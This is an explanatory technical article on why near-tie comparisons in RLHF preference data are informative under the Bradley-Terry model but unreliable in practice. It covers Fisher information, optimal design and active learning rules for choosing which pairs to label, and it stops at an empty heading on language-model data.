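# Why near-tie preference comparisons are informative in theory but noisy in practice

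## Pairwise comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good result. A chess program can learn from wins and losses, but a language model that summarises a letter gets no such score from its environment, so developers have to build one from human data (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*).

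Preference data usually take the form of comparisons. A rater judges which of two items is better, and the recorded answer is called a label. Raters tend to find this easier than giving marks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a rater who cannot tell whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the more accurate of two. Developers use many labels to fit a reward model, which scores any output, and then train the language model to score well. By the standard statistical model, the most informative comparisons are near ties, in which the two items are almost equal in quality, but these are also the ones raters answer least reliably.

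### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Raters watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict those picks, and the system learned to behave in ways the network scored highly. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Raters could also call two clips equally good, which the team recorded as a 50/50 label. If raters called the clips impossible to compare, the team dropped the pair.

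Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, in three steps:

1. Several versions of a language model write summaries of the same post. A rater sees two of them and chooses one.
2. The developers take a language model that can already summarise and add an output layer that produces a single number. They adjust this reward model until the summaries that raters chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected.
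3. The language model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so as to raise the scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting far from its starting point, because the reward model has only ever seen summaries of roughly that kind.

The team released 64,832 comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues then used the same steps to make a general assistant, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). To save time, they had raters rank four to nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine gives 36 comparisons, all from one person.

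The rater takes part only in the first step. The language model then trains only on the fitted score, so a doubtful label that shifts the score also affects the model's training.

### The formula and its loss

To turn choices into scores, developers must assume how the two are related, and almost all of them use the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 as a way to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this history. The model gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. If A is three times as strong as B, A wins three times in four.

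Reward models work with the logarithm of strength, which is the reward r. Write Δ for the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)).

The link function turns the gap Δ into a probability. In the Bradley-Terry model, it is an S-shaped curve, steepest at Δ = 0 and nearly flat at both ends.

To fit the scores, developers look for the ones that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. In practice they minimise the log loss, which for a single label is

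loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) ],

averaged over all labels. This is ordinary logistic regression on reward gaps. The table gives the chance of each choice and what it costs the fit.

| Reward gap Δ | Chance that the rater chooses A | Loss if the rater chooses A | Loss if the rater chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
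| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Chess Elo ratings use the same scale in different units. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points, according to the conversion in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic.

The formula depends only on the gap between two scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves each probability unchanged, which is why Ouyang and colleagues could shift their scores so that human-written answers averaged zero. Since raters normally compare two responses to the same prompt, even adding a different constant for each prompt would leave the loss unchanged. A near tie therefore carries no information about how good the two items are. Two excellent answers and two useless ones can both have a gap near zero. The size of the gap does affect the prediction, which rises from 73 to 88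 percent when the gap doubles from 1 to 2.

### A probability that nobody observes

The Bradley-Terry model was developed around repeated contests. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast two uses of it. Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by users' votes, had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, or more than 26,000 contests per model. In reward model data, each response is typically compared with one other response, once. N responses therefore yield N/2 comparisons, whereas estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes on the order of N log N.

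Repeat labels for the same pair are also rare. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons, although two of their raters agreed only 72 percent of the time.

A single label records either A or B, so it cannot show a 50 percent split. If the rater chose A, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the score gap widens, so the best fit to that label alone is an infinite gap. The rest of the data limits the gap, because the reward model computes all its scores from the text with one shared set of parameters, which must also fit tens of thousands of other choices. The model therefore predicts a near-even split based on other pairs, giving two responses similar scores when the features that raters rewarded elsewhere roughly balance.

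Checking the prediction for a particular pair takes many labels. If a fraction p of all raters would choose A, an estimate of p from m independent labels has variance p(1−p)/m (*Judging with Confidence*, 2025). For an even split, the standard error is 50 percentage points with one label, 29 with three, and 5 with a hundred.

Developers can check many pairs at once instead. Anthropic's researchers grouped pairs by predicted gap and counted how often raters had chosen the higher-scored response. For a reward model trained on helpfulness data alone, the counts followed the Bradley-Terry curve closely. This is good evidence that the predictions are accurate on average, but weak evidence about any single near tie. A group of pairs with predictions near 50 percent will pass the test if raters split evenly on each pair, but also if they lean heavily one way on half the pairs and heavily the other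 way on the rest, and the reward model cannot distinguish the two halves. The opposite error also occurs. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that reward models trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss often put sizeable gaps between clips that raters had called a tie.

A few datasets record several raters per pair, which reveals disagreement that a single label would hide. HelpSteer2 has three to five raters per pair, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), and MultiPref has two crowd workers and two screened experts on each of 10,461 comparisons. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts on a MultiPref comparison gave different verdicts 50.1 percent of the time, on a scale that allowed ties.

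### Three situations behind the same 50 percent

Even many labels on a pair may not show why the votes split evenly. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reprints two summaries of a Reddit post about a road trip across the United States. In the shorter one, the writer asks whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones. In the longer one, the writer first asks for the best route, then asks the same question. Each summary got 11 of the 22 votes, while another pair from the same data split 22 to 0. The score gap that best fits an even vote is zero, but with only 22 votes, the true preference rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31 to 69 percent. Even if it is 50 percent, at least three different situations would produce it.

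Every rater may be indifferent between the two summaries, since both convey the traveller's dilemma. A rater who has to choose picks at random, and might well pick the other summary if asked again next week.

A 50 percent split may instead come from raters with firm, opposite preferences. Suppose half want the shortest possible summary and half want it to keep the question about the route. Each rater would give the same answer every time, and no label would be a mistake. The 50 percent then reflects the mix of raters, so a developer who hired a different mix would get a different number.

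Alternatively, one summary may be better, but the raters can't tell which. Suppose the original post never asks about a route, so the longer summary made that up. The shorter summary is then better, because the task's instructions listed accuracy as one mark of a good summary. Raters who skimmed the post miss the error and guess, so half the labels are wrong.

The Bradley-Terry formula fits all of these equally well. Sun and colleagues derive it from raters who each answer consistently but have personal biases, and they point out that chance within each comparison leads to the same formula. Collecting more data of the usual kind will not show which explanation is right either. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes a comparison by three quantities: the average lean towards one item, the lasting disagreement between raters, and the share of answers that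 would have been a tie or a refusal if the form had allowed it. The paper proves that anonymous forced choices determine only the average lean. At an even split, the same data could come from identical raters who each toss a coin, from two groups with firm, opposing preferences, or from people who would all have declined to choose. Any test that tries to tell two of these cases apart using only such data will be wrong at least half the time about one of them.

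Two changes to the questionnaire would recover some of the missing information. The first is to ask each rater the same question twice. If the road-trip raters are evenly split between two firm preferences, two different raters will disagree about half the time, but each rater will give the same answer both times. The second is to let raters decline to choose, which shows how many would. Neither change can establish that one summary is better, because the model that Saravanan and colleagues use does not include a correct answer, and someone would have to read the post to judge that.

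Each situation calls for a different response. If the raters are indifferent, the tie is real and worth recording as a tie. If they are split into opposed camps, more labels only give a more precise measure of each camp's size, and the developer has to decide whose preference the score should follow. If they missed a real difference, more careful raters or more time per comparison would help.

### Valuable in theory, often thrown away

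Under the Bradley-Terry model, Fisher information, a measure of how precisely one label estimates the reward gap Δ, is highest at Δ = 0. A developer who believes the model should therefore choose near ties to label.

Much of current practice discards near ties or avoids collecting them. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* had raters mark how strongly they preferred a response, and kept only comparisons rated above the weakest option. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) filtered out pairs of similar responses before training its reward model. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), which uses a fixed set of rules in place of a rater, had 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons left after discarding ties. Other developers choose pairs that are unlikely to be near ties. *Visual Preference Optimization with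 Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets a minimum gap and then takes the pairs with the widest gaps above it. *Olmo 3* (2025) paired answers from a model with 32 billion parameters with answers from one with 0.6 billion, and took the larger model's answer as the better one without asking a rater.

Not all developers discard near-tie comparisons, and the evidence for doing so is mixed. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels improved their reward model less than confident ones did, but that including them was still better than leaving them out. A developer buying more labels therefore has a theoretical reason to choose near ties, even though much working practice goes against it. The better choice depends largely on whether, and by how much, raters' reliability falls faster than the Bradley-Terry model predicts as the gap in quality between responses narrows.

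## Why the model gives near ties the most information

The theoretical case for labelling near ties takes only a few lines of calculus. Suppose a developer wants to know the reward gap Δ of one pair and can show that pair to as many raters as the budget allows.

### What one label adds

Let F be the link function, so that a rater picks A with probability F(Δ), and let y be 1 if the rater picks A and 0 if the rater picks B. The log-probability of the label is

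y log F(Δ) + (1 − y) log(1 − F(Δ)).

The derivative of this expression with respect to Δ gives the direction and the force with which the label pushes the estimate of the gap. Writing F′ for the slope of the link function,

push = F′(Δ) · (y − F(Δ)) / [F(Δ)(1 − F(Δ))].

At the true gap the pushes cancel on average, because y averages F(Δ). Fisher information is the variance of the push. If every label pushes feebly, a wrong estimate fits the data almost as well as the right one. Since y has variance F(1 − F), squaring the push and averaging leaves

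information per label = F′(Δ)² / [F(Δ)(1 − F(Δ))].

Atkinson and Woods (2015) use the same expression in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* to weight observations in any experiment with a yes-or-no outcome. The slope F′ of the Bradley-Terry curve equals F(1 − F), so the information reduces to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the rater picks A. The information is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.197 at 1, 0.105 at 2 and 0.045 at 3.

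By the Cramér-Rao bound, an unbiased estimate from n labels has a variance of at least 1/(n × information per label), and the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit gets close to this minimum when n is large. To estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.2, a developer therefore needs 100 labels on an even pair, about 127 at a gap of 1, 238 at a gap of 2 and 553 at a gap of 3.

Near ties give the most information about the gap, even though their votes are the noisiest, because the curve is steep enough there to outweigh the noise. For a given number of votes, the estimate of p is least precise at 50 percent, but the developer wants the gap and has to infer it from p using the curve. Suppose 100 raters judge a pair. If the gap is 1 instead of 0, the expected count for A rises from 50 to 73, while chance typically moves the count by 5. If the gap is 4 instead of 3, the expected count rises from 95 to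 98, and chance moves it by about 2. The first shift is 4.6 times the noise and the second only 1.4 times.

When A is much better than B, nearly everyone picks A, so the developer learns that the gap is large but not how large. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare this to chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player's ability. Exam designers use the same formula to pick questions, since a question reveals most about a candidate who has an even chance of getting it right. The lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* summarize the principle as "measure where uncertainty is highest".

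### Pairs that hardly differ

A reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so a label's value depends on how much it improves the estimates of those parameters.

In the simplest such model, reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, such as its length or its number of errors. Let w be the list of weights and x the list of differences between the two responses' features. Then Δ = w·x, and the information that one label gives about the weights is

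p(1 − p) · x xᵀ.

The second factor, the outer product, is a grid of the products of every pair of entries in x, so it grows with the square of the differences. Shen and colleagues apply the formula to the last layer of a neural reward model, where the score is a weighted sum, and several active learning rules build on it.

If two responses are identical, x is zero. Raters will split evenly, so p(1 − p) will be at its maximum, but the label will contain no information about any weight. If the responses differ only by a comma, the label will contain almost none.

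Suppose reward depends on a single feature, such as the number of factual errors in a summary, and the developer wants to know how much each error lowers the reward. The information about that weight, w, is x²p(1 − p), which equals Δ²p(1 − p)/w². The table sets w to 1.

| Reward gap Δ | Chance of the likelier choice | Information about the gap | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
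| 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.407 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.007 | 0.166 |

The information a label gives about the weight, Δ²p(1 − p), is greatest when Δ·tanh(Δ/2) = 2, where its derivative is zero. This occurs at Δ ≈ 2.40 and p ≈ 0.92. A label on the 55 percent pair gives three times as much information about that pair's gap as a label on the 92 percent pair gives about its own, but about 1/44 as much about the weight.

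Transport researchers arrived at this number in the 1990s. To find out what travellers will pay to save time, they ask people to choose between, for example, a 30-minute journey for 100 pence and a 20-minute journey for 125 pence. The usual advice was to offer marginal choices because these were thought to be the most informative. In *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better* (1998), Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues instead minimised the variance of a single coefficient and got a gap of 2.399, with choice probabilities of 0.917 and 0.083. They tested this approach on motorists' parking choices, and it beat a standard design even though their estimates were further from the values they had assumed in advance. Sanko (2001), reviewing survey designs, reports that the approach could raise t-values (an estimate divided by its standard error) by more than 50 percent. A standard survey would need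 more than twice as many answers to match that.

The catch is that only one coefficient at a time can have its ideal design, and a reward model has thousands.

### Pairs that differ a lot and still tie

When reward depends on several features, two items can have nearly equal rewards but very different features. The two road-trip summaries that split 22 raters evenly may be such a pair. If raters value both brevity and the question about the route, each summary is better on one of them. The differences in x are then large, and p(1 − p) is at its maximum. The developer learns from such a label how raters trade brevity against completeness. The label contains no information about how strongly raters care about the two overall, because doubling both weights would still predict an even split.

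Atkinson and Woods give an example with an intercept and two equally weighted features, each ranging from −1 to 1. The best design puts 59 percent of its trials on combinations in which the features are at opposite extremes and cancel out, giving a 50 percent chance of either outcome. The remaining trials use combinations that give chances of 12 and 88 percent.

Survey designers have disagreed about how evenly matched the options in a choice should be. Huber and Zwerina (1996) showed that, given reasonable prior guesses at the coefficients, designs whose options are balanced in appeal can be more efficient than traditional ones. Scarpa and Rose (2008), in *Design efficiency for non-market valuation with choice modelling*, argue that balance is unlikely to give the most efficient design, and cite work by Barbara Kanninen that puts the best split at around 70/30, depending on the number of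 attributes. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Huber and Zwerina also weigh balance against other principles, such as keeping the overlap between the options' attributes as small as possible.

The dependence on the number of attributes can be worked out for a simple case. Let there be K weights. The designer sets all features but one to their extremes, in combinations that keep them uncorrelated, and tunes the last feature, such as a price, to produce whatever gap is wanted. A common goal is to shrink the joint uncertainty about all the weights, which means maximising the determinant of the information matrix (statisticians call such a design D-optimal). That determinant is proportional to Δ²[p(1 − p)]ᴷ, and the best gap satisfies

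Δ·tanh(Δ/2) = 2/K.

This gives 92 percent for one weight (as found above), 82 percent for two, 74 percent for four, 67 percent for eight, and about 52 percent for a thousand.

So near ties are informative again when the reward model has very many features, but only if the two responses differ widely in ways that might matter. Two near-duplicates from the same language model don't differ enough.

The figure for two weights was already known from dose-response experiments. In a classic data set from 1935, groups of about 60 beetles received eight different doses of insecticide. The analyst fits an intercept, which places the curve, and a slope, which sets its steepness. Atkinson and Woods show that the D-optimal design puts half the trials at each of two doses, with expected kill rates of 17.6 and 82.4 percent. *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters*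 (2009) proves that two symmetric points are enough for both logistic and probit curves. The intercept alone would be easiest to estimate at a kill rate of 50 percent and the slope alone at 92 percent, so the joint optimum falls in between. Bradley-Terry reward models have no intercept, since only differences between scores affect the prediction.

To find the pairs with the right gap, the developer has to already know the weights that the labels are meant to help estimate. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* calls this the design dependence problem. In the beetle example, a design built for a slope of 0.5 is only 5.7 percent efficient if the slope is 2, so it needs about 17 times as many trials as the best design. A design built for a slope of 2 is 41.5 percent efficient if the slope is 0.5. Accounting for uncertainty about the slope also changes the design. *On the robustness of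 locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* (2026) tried six probability distributions for the unknown parameters of a logistic model, and under every one the upper design point moved from where it was in the design based on a single guess.

The lopsided penalty is a modest argument for near ties. A developer who knows the gaps only roughly loses less information by choosing pairs that turn out too close than by choosing pairs whose outcome was already predictable.

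### Finding out which item is better

The developer often does not need to know the size of a gap. Sun and van der Schaar point out that the order of the scores matters more than their values when choosing the best of several responses. For a single pair, the developer then needs only the sign of Δ.

Suppose the developer shows the pair to m raters and goes with the majority. The share of votes for A has a standard error of at most 0.5/√m. For the true share p to lie 1.96 standard errors from an even split, the developer needs about

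m = 1.96² / [4(p − 0.5)²]

labels. With that many, the majority favours the worse item roughly one time in forty. The count is 15 labels at p = 0.75, 384 at 0.55 and 9,604 at 0.51. For small gaps it is close to 15.4/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples the bill.

The same pair can therefore have the most precisely measured gap and the least certain winner. After 384 labels on the 55 percent pair, the standard error of the gap is about 0.10, which is excellent by the standards of the first calculation, but the gap is only 0.20. After as many labels, a pair with a gap of 2 would have a larger standard error, 0.16, but it would be clear which item was better.

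The closer two items are, the less a label reveals about which is better, even though it carries more Fisher information about the gap. Suppose a developer knows the size of the gap and thinks either item is equally likely to be the better one. By Shannon's measure, one label removes 0.7 percent of the uncertainty about which is better when the label favors the better item with probability 0.55, 19 percent at 0.75 and 71 percent at 0.95.

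Scarpa and Rose give survey researchers a rule with the same logic. To distinguish a coefficient from zero, a design must be repeated at least (t × s.e./β)² times, where β is the coefficient, s.e. its standard error from one run and t the required t-value. With a coefficient of 1.2, a standard error of 2 and the conventional t of 1.96, the design needs 11 repetitions. Halving the coefficient while keeping the standard error the same raises that to 43. Scarpa and Rose call these numbers theoretical minimums because the calculation starts from a guess at β.

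Voting on the pair itself also takes more labels than any other way to find the sign, if the reward model's features are any good. In the earlier example of summaries that differ only in their number of errors, suppose the developer does not yet know whether raters mind errors at all. One pair differs slightly and splits raters 51 to 49, and another differs a lot and splits them 92 to 8. The majority of three labels on the second pair is right 98 percent of the time, and it settles the direction of the weight, which also puts the first pair in order. Voting on the first pair would take 9,604 labels. This shortcut works only if small and large differences of the same kind pull raters in the same direction. That may be false of length, for example, because a slightly longer summary can help raters while a much longer one annoys them.

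### What a small gap is worth

A developer who mistakes the worse item for the better one loses Δ. If they toss a coin instead of collecting labels, they lose Δ/2 on average. The table compares this average loss with the number of labels needed to avoid most of it.

| Chance that a rater picks the better item | Reward gap Δ | Labels needed to find the better item | Average loss from tossing a coin |
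|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 15 | 0.55 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 384 | 0.10 |
| 51% | 0.04 | 9,604 | 0.02 |

When the better response wins 75 percent of comparisons, each label saves about 0.036 units of reward, compared with about 0.000002 at 51 percent. For small gaps, the reward saved per label falls with the cube of the gap Δ, because the number of labels needed to identify the better response grows as 1/Δ² while the reward saved by identifying it shrinks in proportion to Δ.

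A loss of 0.04 per choice could justify 9,604 labels if a company faces the same choice millions of times, for instance between two standard refusal messages. Such choices are unusual in reward model data, where most pairs appear once. Training can also amplify small errors. A feature weight with the wrong sign may do little harm between two similar responses, but a great deal once reinforcement learning has moved the language model far in the wrong direction. Getting the weight right therefore matters, but this takes far fewer labels with pairs that differ widely in the feature.

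Statisticians who work on ranking and selection, the problem of picking the best of several options such as crop varieties, have long designed their methods to account for how little small gaps matter. In 1954 Robert Bechhofer introduced what they now call the indifference zone. The experimenter chooses the smallest gap that would matter in practice and the probability of a correct choice that the procedure must guarantee when the true gap is at least that large. Smaller gaps fall inside the zone, where the procedure guarantees nothing because either choice is acceptable. The experimenter then sets the sample size for the hardest case the guarantee covers, a gap exactly at the edge of the zone.

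A developer who does not care about gaps smaller than 0.5 would need 64 labels per pair to reach the one-in-forty error rate used above at a gap of 0.5, where raters split about 62 to 38. A pair with a 51 to 49 split would also get 64 labels, and its verdict would be nearly random, but a wrong verdict would favor a response that is worse by only 0.04.

### Where the claim holds

Near ties are thus the most informative comparisons only in the sense that, if the link function is right, each label gives the most information about the pair's own gap.

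In some settings, that is close to what a developer wants. On a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, each language model has its own score, unconnected to any features. x then has a 1 for one model, a −1 for the other and zeros everywhere else, so its length is the same for every pair, including two equally strong models. Among models whose scores are equally uncertain, the best match to arrange next is therefore the one with the largest p(1 − p), which is an even match. Reward models for text lack this property, because two responses can have similar rewards simply because all their features are similar, which makes x short.

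The condition about the link function applies even on a leaderboard. In general, the information is the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of the vote, and it peaks at 50 percent only because the Bradley-Terry curve is so steep there. If the chance of choosing A rose linearly with the gap, the slope would be constant and an even pair would give the least information.

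## How active learning chooses which pairs to ask about

An active learner starts with a large pool of unlabelled pairs and a reward model trained on a few labels. It scores the pairs, sends the highest-scoring ones to raters, retrains on their answers and repeats the process. The scoring rule determines how many near ties the raters see. Every rule has to use predicted reward gaps because the true gaps are unknown, and early in training the predictions can be far off.

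### Two reasons for predicting 50 percent

The simplest rule, entropy sampling, picks the pairs whose predicted probability p is closest to 50 percent. Entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), measures how unpredictable a label is, and it peaks at 1 bit for an even split. Because p depends only on the predicted gap, this rule always picks the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps in the pool.

Entropy sampling does not distinguish between two reasons a reward model may predict 50 percent. The model may have learned from many similar pairs that raters split evenly on them. This is outcome uncertainty, which more labels won't reduce. Or the model may have learned nothing yet about which way raters lean, in which case a label can reduce its uncertainty, called model uncertainty.

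BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) separates them. It needs a posterior, which is a collection of candidate reward models weighted by how plausible each one is given the labels so far. It scores a pair by the mutual information between the label and the identity of the right candidate:

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions.

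If every candidate gives A a 0.5 chance, both terms are 1 bit and the label provides no information. If half the posterior gives A a 0.9 chance and the other half gives it 0.1, the average is still 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each candidate's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The label then provides 0.53 bits of information. A vote for A would raise the weight of the first half from 50 to 90 percent.

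| A's chance according to the posterior | Average prediction | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Variance across candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for certain | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 or 0.1, equally likely | 50% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 or 0.55, equally likely | 75% | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 for certain | 90% | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy sampling gives the first two pairs the same score. It also ranks the first pair above the third, although the model would learn nothing from a label on the first.

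Computing a full posterior over a large neural network takes a lot of computation, and ensemble disagreement is a substitute that takes much less. The developer trains several reward models on the same labels, usually from different random starting points, and picks the pairs on which their predicted probabilities vary most. This rule also skips the known tie, as the last column shows. Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 for their simulated robots and Atari games, then compared it with random choice, using labels from the tasks' true reward instead of from people. The disagreement rule made learning worse on some tasks, and the team called it a crude approximation.

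### How strongly each rule leans towards near ties

A known tie is worth nothing to BALD, yet near ties have the highest Fisher information. The two facts are compatible because Fisher information measures how sharply a label would pin down the gap, regardless of how much doubt about the gap is left to remove. Let v be the variance of the estimated gap. When v is small, the mutual information is roughly

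½ · p(1 − p) · v,

measured in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). This is half the Fisher information times the remaining doubt.

Ensemble disagreement, measured as the variance of the predicted probability, is about [p(1 − p)]² · v, because a small change in the gap changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much. If the variance v is the same for every pair, mutual information and disagreement both favour near ties, but disagreement favours them more strongly. A pair with a predicted gap of 2 needs 2.4 times the variance of an even pair to have the same mutual information, and 5.7 times the variance to have the same disagreement.

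D-optimal design behaves much like BALD. Adding one pair multiplies the determinant of the information matrix by 1 + p(1 − p)v, so the rule ranks single pairs by p(1 − p)v. Shen and colleagues connect the two methods by noting that the entropy of a Gaussian posterior depends on the determinant of its covariance, so reducing one reduces the other.

For two responses that differ by a comma, v is almost zero, because any error in the weights affects both scores equally. BALD, disagreement and D-optimal design therefore do not select such a pair, whereas entropy sampling would rank it first.

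Other rules leave out p(1 − p). One picks the pair with the largest v, whatever its predicted gap. Another picks the pair with the largest predicted gap, and so avoids near ties. Shen and colleagues trace this last rule to work by Muldrew and others. They reason that a developer who wants high-reward responses may learn more from comparing the apparent best with the apparent worst than from comparing responses in the middle of the range.

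Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim instead to get the direction of every pair in the pool right. Their simpler rule puts a confidence interval around each estimated gap and selects the pair whose interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero. Each pair's score is the half-width of its interval minus the size of its estimated gap. A pair with an estimated gap of 2 and a half-width of 1.5 scores −0.5. Its interval already excludes zero, so its direction is clear. A pair with an estimated gap of 0.1 and a half-width of 0.6 scores 0.5, so the rule selects it first even though its interval is narrower.

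| Rule | Score of a pair | Does it seek near ties? |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy sampling | closeness of p to 50% | Yes, even ones it already knows to be ties |
| Ensemble disagreement | about [p(1 − p)]²v | Strongly, among gaps in equal doubt |
| BALD | about ½p(1 − p)v | Moderately, among gaps in equal doubt |
| D-optimal design | p(1 − p)v | Moderately, among gaps in equal doubt |
| Widest interval | v | No |
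| Largest predicted gap | size of the predicted gap | No, it avoids them |
| Zhao and Jun's greedy rule | half-width minus size of the gap | Yes, until the direction is clear |

Zhao and Jun also derive an ideal way to divide a fixed number of labels among pairs. It minimises the largest ratio of standard error to gap across all pairs, so it prioritises the closest ones. In their example, d unrelated pairs all have a gap of 1 except one, which has a small gap ε. Spreading labels evenly takes on the order of d/ε² labels to determine which item is preferred in every pair, while their rule takes about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, the even split needs 10,000 labels and their rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

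The result assumes that raters follow the link function exactly at every gap, however small, and that no pair is exactly tied. The goal also gives the same weight to misordering a pair with a gap of 0.01 as to misordering one with a gap of 2. The design uses most of its labels to settle the smallest gaps, where, by the arithmetic of the last section, each label saves the least reward. A developer with an indifference zone could stop much earlier.

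### When the rater cannot see the difference

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, object to choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement because raters then get pairs they cannot tell apart. In their work with simulated robots, a clip's reward is the total the robot earns in it, called its return.

They support the objection with a proposition. Suppose each reward model in the ensemble estimates the return of each clip with an independent, normally distributed error, and that all these errors have the same standard deviation c. The estimated gap then varies normally around the true gap Δ. By replacing the logistic curve with a rescaled normal one, they approximate the variance of the predicted probability as

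μ(1 − μ)(1 − 1/t), where μ = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/t)) and t = √(1 + πc²/4).

Disagreement rises as the returns get closer because μ(1 − μ) peaks at Δ = 0. With c = 1, disagreement is 0.063 at a gap of 0, 0.038 at 2 and 0.011 at 4.

The proposition depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent and equal, which makes v the same for every pair. If two clips look almost the same, each network would make almost the same error on both, so the errors would cancel and the ensemble would agree. The proposition therefore supports the claim that disagreement favours pairs with similar returns, but it gives little reason to think that disagreement favours pairs that look similar. For example, a robot that stumbles forward quickly and one that walks steadily can earn equal returns, even though a person could easily tell them apart.

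To check whether small return gaps cause mistakes, Mu and colleagues labelled pairs of 1.5-second clips themselves, following written instructions. For the running cheetah, the instructions were to prefer the clip in which it ran faster and, at similar speeds, the one in which it covered more ground. They labelled 60 pairs at each size of gap, and the share of labels that matched the true reward fell as the gap shrank. Each share has a standard error of up to 6.5 percentage points. The Bradley-Terry model also predicts a fall, so this is evidence that people err on close pairs, but not that they err more often than the model predicts.

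The training experiments used a simulated rater that compares the returns of the full runs from which the two clips came. If the returns differ by less than a fraction ε of the average return of the last ten runs, the rater answers at random. Otherwise, it answers correctly. Mu and colleagues set ε to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. By design, labels for pairs below the threshold contain no information, so a rule that avoids those pairs has a built-in advantage.

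Their own method, S-EPOA, first lets the robot practise without any reward until it has a range of distinct behaviours, called skills. To choose a comparison, it multiplies two terms:

(1 + difference in predicted return between the two skills) × (1 + ensemble disagreement).

It rescales the predicted difference and the disagreement to lie between 0 and 1, so it still selects for disagreement but now also for large predicted differences. The table gives the share of chosen pairs that the simulated rater could distinguish at ε = 0.3. The last two columns follow from these shares, since half of the random answers are correct by chance.

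| Task | Distinguishable, disagreement | Distinguishable, S-EPOA | Correct labels, disagreement | Correct labels, S-EPOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 33% | 48% | 66% | 74% |
| Walker, running | 24% | 46% | 62% | 73% |
| Quadruped, walking | 36% | 38% | 68% | 69% |
| Quadruped, running | 25% | 29% | 63% | 64% |

The gain is large for the cheetah and the walker and small for the quadruped. Mu and colleagues give no figure for randomly chosen pairs, so it is unclear how strongly the disagreement rule favors close pairs and how much of the pool consists of them anyway. They ran a second test with human labels, collecting 20 in each of three runs per method. The labels matched the true reward more often on pairs chosen by S-EPOA than on pairs chosen by three other methods.

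In training, S-EPOA did better than four earlier methods on most of the tasks. With ε = 0.3, it beat one of them, SURF, by 444 to 404 at 500 labels, 464 to 438 at 1,000, 507 to 488 at 2,000 and 569 to 468 at 10,000. Scores varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 116 for SURF at 500 labels and 197 for S-EPOA at 10,000.

Results on the running quadruped task suggest that answerable questions explain only part of S-EPOA's advantage. Practising skills beforehand improved performance considerably under either selection rule, and the new rule improved it further, though the share of distinguishable pairs rose by only three percentage points. S-EPOA also learned faster than the other methods when the simulated rater made no mistakes.

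### Comparisons on language-model data

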